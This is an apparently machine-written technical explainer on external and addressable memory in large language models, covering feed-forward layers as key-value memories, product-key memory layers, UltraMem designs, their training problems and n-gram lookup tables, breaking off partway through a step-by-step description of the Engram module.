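# External and addressable memory for large language models

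## What memory means in a language model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Most of what it can recall about the world, such as the names of capital cities, is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A standard ("dense") model uses nearly all of its weights to process every word. For more than a decade, researchers have also tried to give neural networks another kind of storage, a large collection of entries from which the model reads only a few at a time. The collection may be a trained table inside the model, a library of documents outside it, or a set of vectors saved from text the model processed earlier. People use the word "memory" for all of these, and also for the weights themselves and the text in a chat window.

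### From tokens to a prediction

Given the text "Frankenstein is a novel by", a language model should continue with "Mary Shelley". A program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words ("Frankenstein" may well become two or three tokens). Each token has a number that identifies one row of a trained embedding table. That row is a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and it becomes the first hidden state at the token's position. A hidden state is the vector that represents one position in the text at a given layer.

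The hidden state then passes through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017, and each transformer layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Both read the hidden state, compute something, and add the result back. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule for layer ℓ as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output

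The running sum is called the residual stream, and the usual reference for this view of a transformer is *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021). After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The additive rule matters for memory because any extra module that produces a vector of the right length can add to the sum without changing the shape of the rest of the network.

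Attention moves information between positions. At each position the model computes a query, a key and a value from the hidden state. It compares the query at "by" with the keys of all the earlier positions, gives close matches high weights, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the residual stream at "by". This is how information about Frankenstein reaches the last position.

A model writes one token at a time. Serving software stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache, which grows with the text, so that the model doesn't have to recompute them at each step. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, puts the main part of that model's cache at 890 bytes per token, or about 0.9 gigabytes for a full context of a million tokens. The company's first model used 437 times as much per token, so the same text would need nearly 390 gigabytes.

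### Context ends with the conversation

The KV cache is a kind of memory, which the survey *Memory for Large Language Models* by Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) classes as short-term. It covers only the context, meaning the text currently available to the model. If a user pastes in an encyclopedia article on Frankenstein, attention can fetch Shelley's name from the cache, but the next conversation starts without the name or the rest of the article.

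Operators do keep some caches on disk. DeepSeek does this so that a later request with the same opening text can skip processing that text again. A request that opens differently cannot use the stored cache.

When a model produces "Mary Shelley" without being given an article that contains the name, the name comes from something that persists after the conversation ends. In a dense model, the best-supported candidate is the feed-forward layers.

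### The feed-forward layer as a set of keys and values

A feed-forward layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the hidden state x, a row of d numbers, by one matrix, applies a simple function f to each number that comes out, and multiplies the result by a second matrix:

y = f(xK)V

K has d rows and m columns, V has m rows and d columns, and m is often four times d. (Many current models add a third matrix, which does not affect the argument.) The same formula, written out, is a sum over m pairs of vectors:

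y = f(x·k₁)v₁ + f(x·k₂)v₂ + … + f(x·kₘ)vₘ

Here each k is a column of K and each v is the matching row of V. This closely resembles attention, which also scores x against each key, weights each value by its score, and adds up the weighted values. But here the keys and values are trained weights instead of vectors computed from the current text, and without a softmax the scores need not sum to one. A slot is one key with its value.

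The algebra leaves open what the slots hold. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) examined this in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 slots per layer. They sampled 160 keys, collected the 25 stretches of training text that scored highest for each, and asked graduate students to find what the stretches had in common. The students found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average. One key in the first layer scored highest on text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer scored highest on text about television shows.

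The evidence about values is thinner. Geva and colleagues converted each value vector into a ranking of possible next tokens, then checked whether the top token was the one that really followed the text with the highest score for that key. In the first ten layers it almost never was. From layer 11 upwards the rate climbed to about 3.5%, which is thousands of times better than chance and still leaves more than 96% of slots without a match. And in at least 68% of examples the top prediction of a whole layer differed from the top prediction of every single slot in it. So Shelley's name probably does not sit in one row waiting for someone to read it out. More likely, many slots in several layers each push the residual stream some way towards it. (Storage is not completely diffuse either: *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites later research that traced individual facts to particular neurons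 and edited them there.)

Another of their measurements matters more for how much computation memory requires. On a typical input, only 10% to 50% of the slots in a layer had a score above zero. The model still has to score all 4,096 keys for every token to find those slots, because a dense layer has no index.

### Why more facts mean more computation

In that model d is 1,024 and m is 4,096, so K and V together hold 2 × 1,024 × 4,096, or about 8.4 million, weights. Each weight requires one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes about 16.8 million FLOPs (floating-point operations) per token in each layer. Each additional slot adds 2,048 weights and 4,096 FLOPs. The model performs these operations for every token it processes, including those in recipes and tax forms, where the author of Frankenstein is irrelevant.

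Estimates of how much a parameter (trained weight) can store make it possible to calculate how much computation each stored fact adds. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimate about 2 bits per parameter, according to the summary in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* by Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026). *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates 3.6 bits for GPT-style models. If each parameter stores 2 bits and requires 2 FLOPs per token, a dense model does roughly one operation per token for each bit it stores. Another team that Basareh and colleagues cite estimated that memorizing Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about 1 trillion parameters. A dense model of that size would do about 2 trillion operations per token. The Wikidata estimate may be too high because it is based on fairly short training runs.

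Basareh and colleagues dispute the straight-line relation. They trained one-layer transformers on sets of 45 to 49,920 random made-up facts and searched for the narrowest model that could memorize each set perfectly. The width needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. If that carried over to real models, they could store many more facts with little extra width. But in this set-up every entity has its own token, so the embedding table grows along with the facts, and the paper counts the table separately. On the input side, the model reads this table by address, one row per token, so the result arguably supports lookup more than it undermines it.

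Dense storage may also use up layers. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that transformers have to "simulate retrieval through computation". It reproduces an example from earlier interpretability work, in which researchers gave a model the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales" and translated its hidden state at "Wales" into words, layer by layer. The translation describes Wales the country in the first three layers, a royal title in layers 4 and 5, and Diana only at layer 6. A table with an entry for the whole name could in principle have supplied that information at once, leaving the early layers free for something else.

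All the alternatives to dense storage have a gap between total parameters, which are all the weights a model stores, and active parameters, which are those it uses for one token. Active parameters largely determine the computation per token. In a dense model the two counts are nearly equal. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters in its main network and 196 billion in lookup tables, but only 8 billion are active for each token it reads and 16 billion, about 2% of the total, for each token it writes.

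The parameters a model leaves inactive on any one token can still improve its performance across many tokens. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces the feed-forward layer with many smaller networks and uses a few of them per token. Cheng and colleagues trained a dense model with 4.1 billion parameters and an MoE model with 26.7 billion on the same 262 billion tokens. Both had 3.8 billion active parameters. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the dense model scored 33.0 and the MoE model scored 48.8.

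### Four questions to ask of any memory

Networks that read selectively from storage predate the transformer. Weston, Chopra and Bordes (2014), in *Memory Networks*, put sentences into numbered slots, up to 14 million of them, and trained a scoring function to pick the one or two relevant to a question. For "Where is the milk now?" the search first returns "Joe left the milk", then, with that sentence added to the question, "Joe travelled to the office", and the answer is "office". New sentences can be added at any time without changing the weights. For training, however, someone had to label which sentences supported each answer, because no error signal can flow back through a hard choice of the single best match. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015), in *End-To-End Memory Networks*, removed the need for these labels by replacing the hard choice with a softmax over all the slots. On 20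 toy question-answering tasks, with 1,000 training problems each, their error averaged 12.6%, against 6.7% for the version with labels. The softmax also scores every slot, so computation grows with the size of the memory, as it does in a dense layer. Much of the later work tries to train from ordinary text while reading only a few slots.

The designs that came out of this work differ in many details. Zhoubian and colleagues sort them by the form of the memory, when it changes and how long it lasts. How the model finds an entry and where the result enters the model also affect what resources a design needs and what it is good for. This suggests four questions. The first is what the memory holds, because a person can read and correct text much more easily than trained vectors. The second is how the model finds an entry, which determines whether a bigger memory is slower. The third is when writing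 happens, because a memory that only training can write to will be out of date by the time anyone uses it. The fourth is where the result enters the model. All the layers above layer 2 can process a vector added there, but no layers process a correction to the final probabilities.

| Design | What it holds | How the model finds an entry | When writing happens | Where the result enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
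| Dense feed-forward layer | Trained keys and values | Scores the hidden state against every key | Training | Residual stream, at every layer |
| Memory layer | Trained keys and values, often millions | Compares a query with trained keys and reads the best few | Training | In place of the feed-forward layer, at a few layers |
| N-gram table | Trained rows | Computes row numbers from the last few tokens | Training | Residual stream, through a gate, at a few layers |
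| Mixture-of-experts | Small trained feed-forward networks | A router scores the experts from the hidden state and picks a few | Training | In place of the feed-forward layer, at most layers |
| Text retrieval | Passages of text | Searches an index of the passages | Any time, by editing the collection | The prompt, as extra tokens; in some designs the output probabilities |
| Key-value bank | Attention keys and values computed from text | Matches attention queries against stored keys | Any time, by running the model over new text | Attention layers |

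A memory layer might store the fact that Mary Shelley wrote *Frankenstein* in one slot, with a key that matches the hidden state at the end of "Frankenstein is a novel by" and a value that pushes the prediction towards "Mary". The query comes from the hidden state, so other wordings of the question can reach the same slot if training has given them similar hidden states. In *Memory Layers at Scale*, Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024) trained layers with up to 64 million slots, using product keys to avoid scoring every slot individually.

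An n-gram table is indexed by only the last few tokens. At the end of the example those are "a novel by", which is the same for every novelist, so the row they select can't identify the author. The useful lookup happens right after "Frankenstein", where the tokens that make up the title select rows that training can associate with the book and its author. Attention then has to carry the information forward to "by". The lookup still saves a lot of work, because the model reads only a tiny part of the tables for each token. By the figures in *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), the tables of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash have 768 million rows, and the model reads 48 of them per token.

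A mixture-of-experts model has no designed entry for Shelley. Each expert is a feed-forward network with its own keys and values, and the name would be spread across the slots of the experts that the router tends to choose for text about books. In OLMoE-1B-7B, one of the open models that Raman, Bajamal and Rawassizadeh (2026) examine in *MoEXViz*, the router picks 8 of 64 experts at each layer, and the model computes every slot in those 8. It is debatable whether this counts as memory.

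Text retrieval stores a sentence as plain text, such as "Frankenstein is an 1818 novel by Mary Shelley." A search program finds the sentence and copies it into the prompt, where it becomes ordinary context. The copy is lost when the conversation ends, but the original stays in the collection, where anyone with a text editor can correct it. A key-value bank stores the keys and values that the model computed when it read the sentence, so attention at "by" can use them as if the sentence were still in the prompt. These are the same kind of vectors as in the KV cache, but the bank keeps them after the conversation ends. They also depend on the exact weights that produced them. Weston and colleagues noticed in 2014 that vectors saved during training "go stale" as the weights change, so they stored the original words.

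## Memory layers with trained keys

Most slots in a feed-forward layer contribute little or nothing for a given token, so the layer could reduce computation by using only the k slots with the highest scores. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2023), in *Approximating Two-Layer Feedforward Networks for Efficient Transformers*, point out that this removes less than half of it, because the layer still has to score every key. With about a million slots, the scoring alone is prohibitive, according to *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (2026).

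Search software for large collections of vectors uses an index to get around this, usually an approximate one that groups similar vectors together. But each training step changes the keys, so the index goes out of date and the software has to rebuild it. A 2016 design by Jack Rae and others had this problem. Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2019), in *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys*, avoided it by giving the keys a structure that makes a separate index unnecessary.

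### A product-key lookup, step by step

Like a feed-forward layer, a memory layer processes each position separately, so it moves no information between positions. *Direct access attention* (2026) distinguishes memory layers from attention on this basis.

1. A small trained network, often a single matrix, turns the hidden state into a query q of d numbers (512 in the original design).
2. The layer cuts q into two halves, q₁ and q₂.
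3. It holds two sets of n sub-keys, each sub-key d/2 numbers long. It scores q₁ against every sub-key in the first set and q₂ against every sub-key in the second, using dot products.
4. It keeps the k best sub-keys on each side.
5. It pairs them in all possible ways, which makes k² candidates, and adds the two scores in each pair.
6. It keeps the k best candidates and turns their scores into weights with a softmax.
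7. It reads the k values that belong to those candidates and returns their weighted sum.

A full key is one sub-key from the first set followed by one from the second. So n sub-keys a side define n² keys, each with its own trained value, and the layer never has to write the full keys out. The sum in step 5 is the true score of the full key, because the dot product of two long vectors is the sum of the dot products of their halves:

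q·(c, c′) = q₁·c + q₂·c′

The search is also exact, meaning that it never misses a slot that belongs among the best k. If a key's first sub-key ranks below the top k first sub-keys, then at least k other first sub-keys score higher. Pairing each of those with the same second sub-key gives at least k full keys that score higher, so the original key can't be among the best k.

With four sub-keys a side, the 16 slots form a four-by-four grid. Suppose k is 2, the row scores are 4, 1, 3 and 0, and the column scores are 0, 5, 1 and 2. The layer keeps rows 1 and 3 and columns 2 and 4. The candidates are row 1 with column 2 (score 9), row 3 with column 2 (8), row 1 with column 4 (6) and row 3 with column 4 (5). The layer selects the first two, and the softmax gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The output is 0.73 times the first slot's value plus 0.27 times the second's. This took eight comparisons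 of half-length vectors, whereas scoring all the keys would have taken 16 comparisons of full-length vectors, or four times the work.

The saving grows with the memory. For N slots, a full search takes on the order of N × d operations, and the product-key search takes

O((√N + k²) × d)

With 1,024 sub-keys a side, N is 1,048,576. Scoring every full key would take about 537 million multiplications for each query. Scoring the sub-keys takes 2 × 1,024 × 256, or about half a million, which is 1,024 times fewer. At k = 32 there are also 1,024 candidates to compare, as many as there are sub-keys on a side. (The formula is a little harsh on that second term. The sub-key scores are already available by then, so each candidate requires only one addition.)

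Lample and colleagues run four lookups, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own query network and sub-keys, but all four share the same values, and the layer adds up their outputs. With 32 slots per head, the layer reads 128 values for each token. In a model with hidden states of 1,024 numbers, the queries, sub-key scores and weighted sum take about 8.7 million FLOPs per token, compared with 16.8 million for the dense layer with 4,096 slots. The memory layer does about half the arithmetic and has 256 times as many slots, whose values total just over a billion parameters.

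Lample and colleagues tested the layer on 28 billion words of English news, replacing one feed-forward layer with a memory of 262,144 slots. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. A 12-layer model with one memory reached 15.6, slightly better than a 24-layer model without one, which reached 16.0, and it ran almost twice as fast. In a six-layer model, enlarging the memory from 16,384 slots to about a million lowered perplexity from 23.0 to 18.0, while speed stayed at about 36,000 words per second. With ordinary keys and the same million slots, that model ran at 1,200 words per second.

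The memory's position also affected performance, which was best at layer 5 of the six-layer model and worst at layer 1. The team guesses that a useful query depends on the more abstract features that earlier layers compute, and that some later layers are needed to process the result.

### Sharing one pool between layers

Product keys made it possible to search large memories with little arithmetic, but for several years few people built them at the size of current language models. Berges and colleagues at Meta attribute this partly to hardware, because a memory layer spends most of its time fetching values and developers of accelerator software had concentrated on dense matrix multiplication. Their paper *Memory Layers at Scale* keeps the product-key search and changes most of the design around it.

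All the memory layers in their model read from one shared pool of slots, so a second or third layer adds hardly any parameters, but each one replaces a feed-forward layer. To explore this trade-off, the team varied the number and placement of memory layers in a model of 373 million parameters and measured the loss on correct TriviaQA answers (lower is better). One memory layer, at layer 12, gave a loss of 8.34. Three at layers 4, 12 and 20 gave 7.20, and three placed closer together did worse. With six, the loss rose to 7.73, presumably because the model had lost too many feed-forward layers. The team settled on three memory layers, spread widely around the middle.

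They also added a gate. If y is the weighted sum of values and x the hidden state, the output is

(y ⊙ silu(xW₁))W₂

where W₁ and W₂ are trained matrices and ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number. The silu function returns nearly zero for strongly negative inputs and nearly the input itself for large positive ones. The current hidden state can thus suppress or amplify each component of what the lookup returned. The gain was modest, from 8.34 to 8.09 on the same measure.

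The team's largest memory has 8,192 sub-keys per side, which makes 67 million slots, each with a value of 2,048 numbers. At two bytes per number, the values occupy about 275 gigabytes, before counting the extra numbers that training keeps for each parameter. The team splits the memory across GPUs by cutting every value into slices and storing one slice of each value on each GPU. Each GPU receives the slot numbers selected by all the GPUs in its group, adds up its slices of those values, and sends each partial sum to the GPU that needs it. This way, a popular slot creates the same amount of work on every GPU. The standard PyTorch routine for reading and summing rows moved less than 400 gigabytes per second on an Nvidia H100. The team's replacement moved 3 terabytes per second, close to the chip's limit, and made the whole operation six times faster. During training, many tokens can update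 the same row at once, so the team also wrote and compared several schemes for handling these updates.

In the main experiment, the team kept the base model at 1.3 billion parameters and enlarged the memory. They trained all the memory models on one trillion tokens. The comparison model, Llama 2 7B, was trained on two trillion tokens and used ten times the FLOPs.

| Model | Total parameters | NaturalQuestions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
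|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 1.3B | 1.3 billion | 7.8 | 32.6 | 13.9 |
| With 1 million slots | 3.4 billion | 13.7 | 42.9 | 16.7 |
| With 4 million slots | 9.8 billion | 14.4 | 51.2 | 18.6 |
| With 16 million slots | 35.6 billion | 20.1 | 58.7 | 20.7 |
| With 64 million slots | 138.7 billion | 20.8 | 62.1 | 20.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 25.1 | 64.0 | 25.0 |

(The paper rounds slot counts and parameters in powers of two, hence "64 million" slots and "128B" memory parameters.)

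On TriviaQA, the largest memory nearly doubled the dense model's score and came close to the 7B model's, but it used about 20 times the 7B model's total parameters. That trade is worthwhile only where storage costs much less than computation. The last fourfold increase in slots added less than a point on NaturalQuestions and nothing on HotpotQA. More storage probably helps less on HotpotQA because its questions require combining facts from more than one article as well as recalling them.

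With only a million slots, the memory models scored about as well on question answering as dense models that use two to four times the compute. On TriviaQA, for instance, the 720-million-parameter base model with a memory scored 36.7, higher than the dense 1.3-billion-parameter model.

Berges and colleagues then added 64 billion memory parameters to an 8-billion-parameter model and trained it alongside a dense one on the same data. After a trillion tokens, the memory model scored 68.2 on TriviaQA, against 63.6 for the dense model, and 63.0 against 59.7 on MMLU, a set of exam questions across many subjects. The MMLU gap had been much wider after 200 billion tokens (50.1 against 41.4), which fits the team's suggestion that memory helps a model learn facts faster. The paper also reports significant gains in coding, but the memory model scored about two points higher on one coding test, HumanEval,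 and about two points lower on another, MBPP.

### UltraMem: richer scores and reusable values

*Ultra-Sparse Memory Network*, by Huang, Min and colleagues at ByteDance (2024), took the 2019 design in another direction. Its design, UltraMem, starts from a weakness in how product keys add scores. In the grid with 16 slots above, the best two slots shared column 2. The runner-up always shares a row or column with the winner, because changing both coordinates can only lower the sum further. More generally, if one column beats another in one row, it beats it in every row. A query therefore can't favour two unrelated slots without also favouring the slots where their rows and columns cross.

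UltraMem gives each row and each column two scores instead of one and combines them through a small trained matrix C:

score(i, j) = rᵢᵀ C cⱼ

Here rᵢ is the pair of scores for row i and cⱼ the pair for column j. The best column can now depend on the row. Huang and colleagues call this Tucker-decomposed retrieval, after a method of factoring large arrays of numbers. The exact search no longer works, because the best slots may lie outside the best rows and columns. Instead, the layer approximates C by the product of two vectors, which reduces each row and column to a single score. It uses those scores to shortlist slots, then applies the full formula to the shortlisted slots. The shortlist can miss a good slot, so the team added a training penalty that keeps C close to its approximation.

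The second change, implicit value expansion, makes one stored value serve as several. The layer has four trained matrices, and each slot in an enlarged grid points to a stored value together with one of the matrices to multiply it by. The grid has four times as many slots as the table has rows. Multiplying every selected value separately would be wasteful, so the layer first adds up all the selected values that go with the same matrix and then multiplies each sum once. The expansion increases the model's computation by 6.6%. (*MIDUS* (2025) does something comparable with a separate key space for each attention head and one compact bank from which it derives all their values.)

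In UltraMem, Huang and colleagues also split the memory into several smaller tables, three in their smallest model and six in their largest. A query finds the right slot less easily as a table grows, and one enormous table is hard to distribute evenly over GPUs. Each table belongs to one memory layer, unlike Meta's shared pool. Each memory layer takes its input from one transformer layer and returns its output a few layers later, so the lookup can run at the same time as the layers in between.

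The team added the changes one by one to a 151-million-parameter base model with about 1.5 billion memory parameters. Together, the changes reduced validation loss from 2.828 to 2.736. The new scoring reduced it by 0.008 and value expansion by 0.017. Two simpler changes contributed more, at 0.022 each: halving the length of the values while doubling their number, and using a better learning-rate schedule for the values.

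The result on value length conflicts with *Memory Layers at Scale*, where shorter, more numerous values made every measure worse. Unlike that paper, Huang and colleagues also doubled the number of values each token reads, so the amount of data per lookup stayed the same. It is unclear whether this explains the conflict.

The largest UltraMem model adds memory to a 1.6-billion-parameter base, for 21.4 billion parameters in total. It scored 66.4 on TriviaQA, against 57.3 for a dense 6.5-billion-parameter model that does almost four times the computation per token. On DROP, which tests reading comprehension, it scored 30.0 against the dense model's 33.1. UltraMem has the higher headline average in the paper (48.3 against 46.2), but that average covers only benchmarks on which scores rose steadily during training. Over all ten benchmarks the two models are nearly equal, at 40.9 and 41.0. A plain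 product-key memory of the same size scored 48.9 on TriviaQA, so UltraMem's modifications seem to be worthwhile.

### UltraMemV2: a memory in every block

The next version, *UltraMemV2* (Huang, Bao and colleagues, 2025), puts a memory layer in every transformer block and keeps the feed-forward layer as well. The team aimed to match MoE models that use eight experts per token, and UltraMemV2 roughly did so on the team's benchmarks.

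To find out how many memory layers to use, the team compared models with 2, 5, 10 and 20, holding the total number of values read and the total computation constant. Validation loss soon stopped improving, but average scores on downstream benchmarks kept rising, by 2.3 points from 2 to 5 layers, 0.9 from 5 to 10, and 1.1 from 10 to 20. Berges and colleagues had found that using more than three memory layers hurt performance. Huang and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that the results differ because each additional memory layer removes a feed-forward layer in Meta's design but not in UltraMemV2. Models with only a few memory layers also gained less from a final stage of training on high-quality text, but this shortfall disappeared once every block had a memory layer.

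The values changed as well. Following Xu Owen He's PEER design, each slot now holds two vectors, p and v. A selected slot with score s contributes

s (p·x) v

to the sum, where x is the hidden state. In the older designs a slot always returns the same vector, scaled by how well its key matched. Here the slot makes a second comparison with the hidden state before it adds anything, much as a slot in a feed-forward layer does. Reading 24 such pairs worked clearly better than reading 48 single values, for the same computation and the same amount of data fetched.

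The team also simplified other parts. They reduced the four value expansion matrices to one, because the parameters were more useful in the feed-forward layer. They also removed the penalty on C, after finding that C stayed close to its approximation without it and that removing it raised benchmark scores by 0.3 points.

The memory and the feed-forward layer in each block still compete for computation. Short keys make the lookup inaccurate, while long keys use operations that the feed-forward layer could have used. In a model with 500 million active parameters, the best split gave about 17% of the computation to the memory. Letting each layer also read its neighbours' tables, for nine tables in all, raised benchmark scores by a point. Sixteen tables brought no further gain because the extra searching took computation from the feed-forward layers.

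At the largest scale, with 2.5 billion active parameters, the team compared two models. One stored 120 billion parameters and read 256 values per layer, while the other stored 60 billion and read 768. After the final stage of training, the smaller model scored higher on both of the team's benchmark collections (69.1 to 68.3 and 30.0 to 27.9). Beyond some size, reading more of the memory may therefore improve scores more than enlarging it, although every additional value read makes the model slower.

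### Slots that training never reaches

A memory layer can have a million slots and use only a fraction of them. Training adjusts a value only when a lookup selects it. Keys start at random positions, and if the queries cluster in one region, training updates only the slots near that region and the rest stay random.

Lample and colleagues measured this by counting how many slots the model selected at least once on a test set. With a million slots, the model used 25.8% of them and reached a perplexity of 19.8. A memory a quarter of that size, with nearly all its slots in use, did equally well. To increase usage, they applied batch normalization to the queries, which shifts and rescales each component to a standard mean and spread across a batch of examples. The queries then cover more of the key space. Usage rose to 80.3% and perplexity fell to 18.0. More heads, or more slots per head, also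 raised usage.

Product keys themselves help the model use more of its memory. With 16,384 slots, they raised the share of slots used from 19.6% with ordinary keys to 100%. This is probably because each sub-key is shared by 128 slots, so selecting one slot also trains part of the keys of the others that share it.

High usage can hide how few slots receive much weight, though. Kim and Jung (2020), in *Large Product Key Memory for Pretrained Language Models*, added memories at layers 4 and 8 of BERT, an earlier model that Google trained to fill in missing words. Nearly every slot was at some point among the 32 that a head selected. But at layer 4 only 2.2% of the slots ever ranked first, and the softmax gives most of the weight to the top-ranked slots. BERT's predictions of missing words improved, but its results on the practical tasks people used it for did not.

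Kim and Jung blame what they call catastrophic drift. While a slot goes unselected, the rest of the network keeps changing, so the slot's value fits the network less and less well and the slot becomes even less likely to be selected. Both of their remedies slow the changes around the memory. The first is to train the model without a memory and add one afterwards. The second is to keep the feed-forward layer and add the memory's output to its output, so that the block doesn't start by returning noise. At layer 4, the share of slots that ever ranked first rose from 2.2% to 97.4% with the first remedy, 75% with the second, and 98.2% with both. Adding a memory to a finished model raises the same problem. *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (2026) tests a version for the open model Qwen that keeps the feed-forward layer and multiplies the memory's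 output by 0.01 at the start.

MoE models train for even usage directly, with a penalty called a balance loss. UltraMemV2 reports mixed results with such a penalty, which helped when each lookup read 47 values and hurt when each read 94. Huang and colleagues conclude that the benefit depends on how few slots a lookup activates. Even usage may have little value beyond getting all the slots trained.

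### Unstable selection

Training can also fail when the scores become too large. If queries and keys grow during training, the gaps between scores grow too, and the softmax gives almost all the weight to one slot. The gradient for each value is proportional to its weight, so the other selected slots are barely updated. *MSN* (2026) reports this problem in its recommendation system, which uses product keys, and describes how it leads to collapse, in which a few slots dominate and the memory becomes equivalent to a small dense layer with only k units.

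The usual fix is to normalize queries and keys so that the scores stay within a steady range. *MSN* does this and also computes the sub-keys through additional trained transformations, which let some gradient through even when selection has become concentrated. Berges and colleagues normalize when they attach a large memory to a small base model, where they found training could become unstable. In UltraMem, normalization raised the final loss by only 0.001 and removed most of the spikes in perplexity during training. Normalization makes training more stable, but one shouldn't expect it to improve a run that was already going well.

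Removing the softmax more directly stops the selected slots from competing. Csordás and colleagues recommend a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative scores with zero and leaves each positive score independent of the others. When Huang and colleagues removed the softmax from their baseline in 2024, training loss fell by 0.034 and validation loss by 0.006. But a softmax also keeps the output small because its weights sum to one, so the starting values require more care without it. Both UltraMem designs set these values so that a memory layer's output initially varies about as much as a feed-forward layer's, and the second paper reports that training is otherwise very prone to diverge.

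Berges and colleagues also tried adding randomly chosen slots to each selection and adding one fixed slot to every selection as an anchor. The gains were small and didn't hold consistently in larger models, and the additions slowed training, so the team left both out.

### Sparse gradients

Even with perfectly balanced selection, each slot gets few updates. If every token reads 128 of 1,048,576 slots, a given slot is read on average once in 8,192 tokens, far less often than slots in a dense layer are active. Lample and colleagues compensated by training the values with a learning rate of 0.001, four times that of the other weights, to make each update larger.

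UltraMem starts training the values at ten times the normal learning rate and steadily lowers it to the normal rate, which was one of the two largest improvements it lists. UltraMemV2 repeated the comparison over a much longer run, starting at four times the normal rate. The higher rate was well ahead after about 400 billion tokens. By 1.4 trillion tokens, the difference in loss had vanished, and the model trained at the normal rate throughout scored 0.4 points higher on benchmarks. Apparently, a slot no longer needs the higher rate once it has been selected often enough.

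Sparse updates are also useful after training, because a developer can fine-tune a few selected slots and leave the rest of the model unchanged, as in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025).

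## Tables addressed by the text itself

A table addressed by the text needs no search, because a fixed rule converts the current token, or the last few tokens, into a row number. The phrase "of Wales" therefore selects the same rows throughout training, whatever the surrounding text. A memory layer has to search for its slots with a query made from the hidden state, so the slots it selects for a phrase can change whenever training adjusts the weights.

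A table addressed by the text itself has no keys to train and no queries that could stop selecting some of its rows. Each row is trained as often as its tokens appear in the training text. Serving software can also compute the row numbers directly from the text and start fetching the rows before the model runs. However, the wider context doesn't affect which row is selected. At the word "bank", a memory layer can read different slots in texts about rivers and about loans, but a table indexed by "bank" always returns the same row.

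### One row per token and layer

Every language model has one table of this kind, the embedding table that supplies the first hidden state. Gemma 3n, Google's 2025 model for users' own devices, adds another row per token for every layer, which Google calls per-layer embeddings. According to Google's *Introducing Gemma 3n*, these improve the model's quality without using more of the accelerator's fast memory.

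The two smallest Gemma 4 models also use per-layer embeddings. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, and the smallest model, E2B, has 35 layers and 2.34 billion parameters in per-layer embeddings, or about 256 numbers per row. For each token, the model reads one row per layer, about 9,000 of the 2.34 billion numbers, which is why Google describes E2B as having 2.3 billion "effective" parameters out of 5 billion.

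Within a layer, attention and the feed-forward network update the hidden state as usual. As Sebastian Raschka describes the design, the updated hidden state then gates the layer's vector for the current token, and the model adds a projection of the result to the residual stream at the end of the layer.

A single token's row can only hold what is useful wherever that token appears. The row for "Wales" can hold facts about the country, but the row for "of" can't hold much. The meaning of "Princess of Wales" depends on the whole phrase, which has no row of its own.

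### Rows for phrases

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion pairs and a million billion triples, so no table can have a row for each. Two designs from early 2025 deal with this differently.

The first, SCONE, stores vectors only for frequent n-grams. Yu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Embedding Layers in Language Models*, train a separate network to compute these vectors. After training, they run this network once over the whole list of n-grams and store the results, so the finished model only looks them up. Developers can improve the vectors by lengthening the list or enlarging the separate network, without adding computation when the model is in use. With both enlarged, a SCONE model outperformed a 1.9-billion-parameter baseline while using half the FLOPs per token. However, the separate network adds computation during training.

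*Over-Tokenized Transformer* (2025) takes the second approach, which it calls over-encoding (later papers write OverEncoding). It includes every n-gram, and they all share a table of m rows. To find an n-gram's row, the model treats the n-gram as one large number, divides it by m and keeps the remainder. For example, with a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens and a table of 997 rows, token 12 followed by token 345 makes 12,345, which leaves a remainder of 381, so the model reads row 381. Token 13 followed by token 342 makes 13,342, which also leaves 381, so two unrelated pairs share a row, which is called a hash collision. The model adds up the vectors for the current token, the last two tokens and so on up to the last n, and uses the sum as its input embedding.

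Performance improved steadily as the table grew. Cheng and colleagues later tested OverEncoding and their own design separately on the same MoE model, enlarging the table in each. Both versions improved, but their own design gained much more from the same number of parameters. A plausible reason is that OverEncoding mixes its vectors into the input before any layer has run, when the model has no context yet for filtering out bad ones.

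### Engram, step by step

Cheng and colleagues, at Peking University and DeepSeek, published their design for a module named Engram in January 2026. The module is called Deep Sparse Embedding in the version of the paper published at ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference. Their main test model, Engram-27B, has 30 layers and 26.7 billion parameters, 5.7 billion of which are in Engram modules at layers 2 and 15. The steps below follow one module at the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales", assuming that each word and the comma are single tokens.

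1. **Merge equivalent tokens.** Tokenizers assign different numbers to "Wales" with and without a space in front, and to upper-case and lower-case forms. A precomputed map P replaces each token x with a standard form, x′ = P(x). In a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens this removes 23% of the distinct entries. One group contains 54 versions of the letter "a", including accented ones. The merging affects only the table lookup, and the rest of the model still processes the original tokens.

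2. **Form the suffix n-grams.** These are the runs of merged tokens that end at the current position t:

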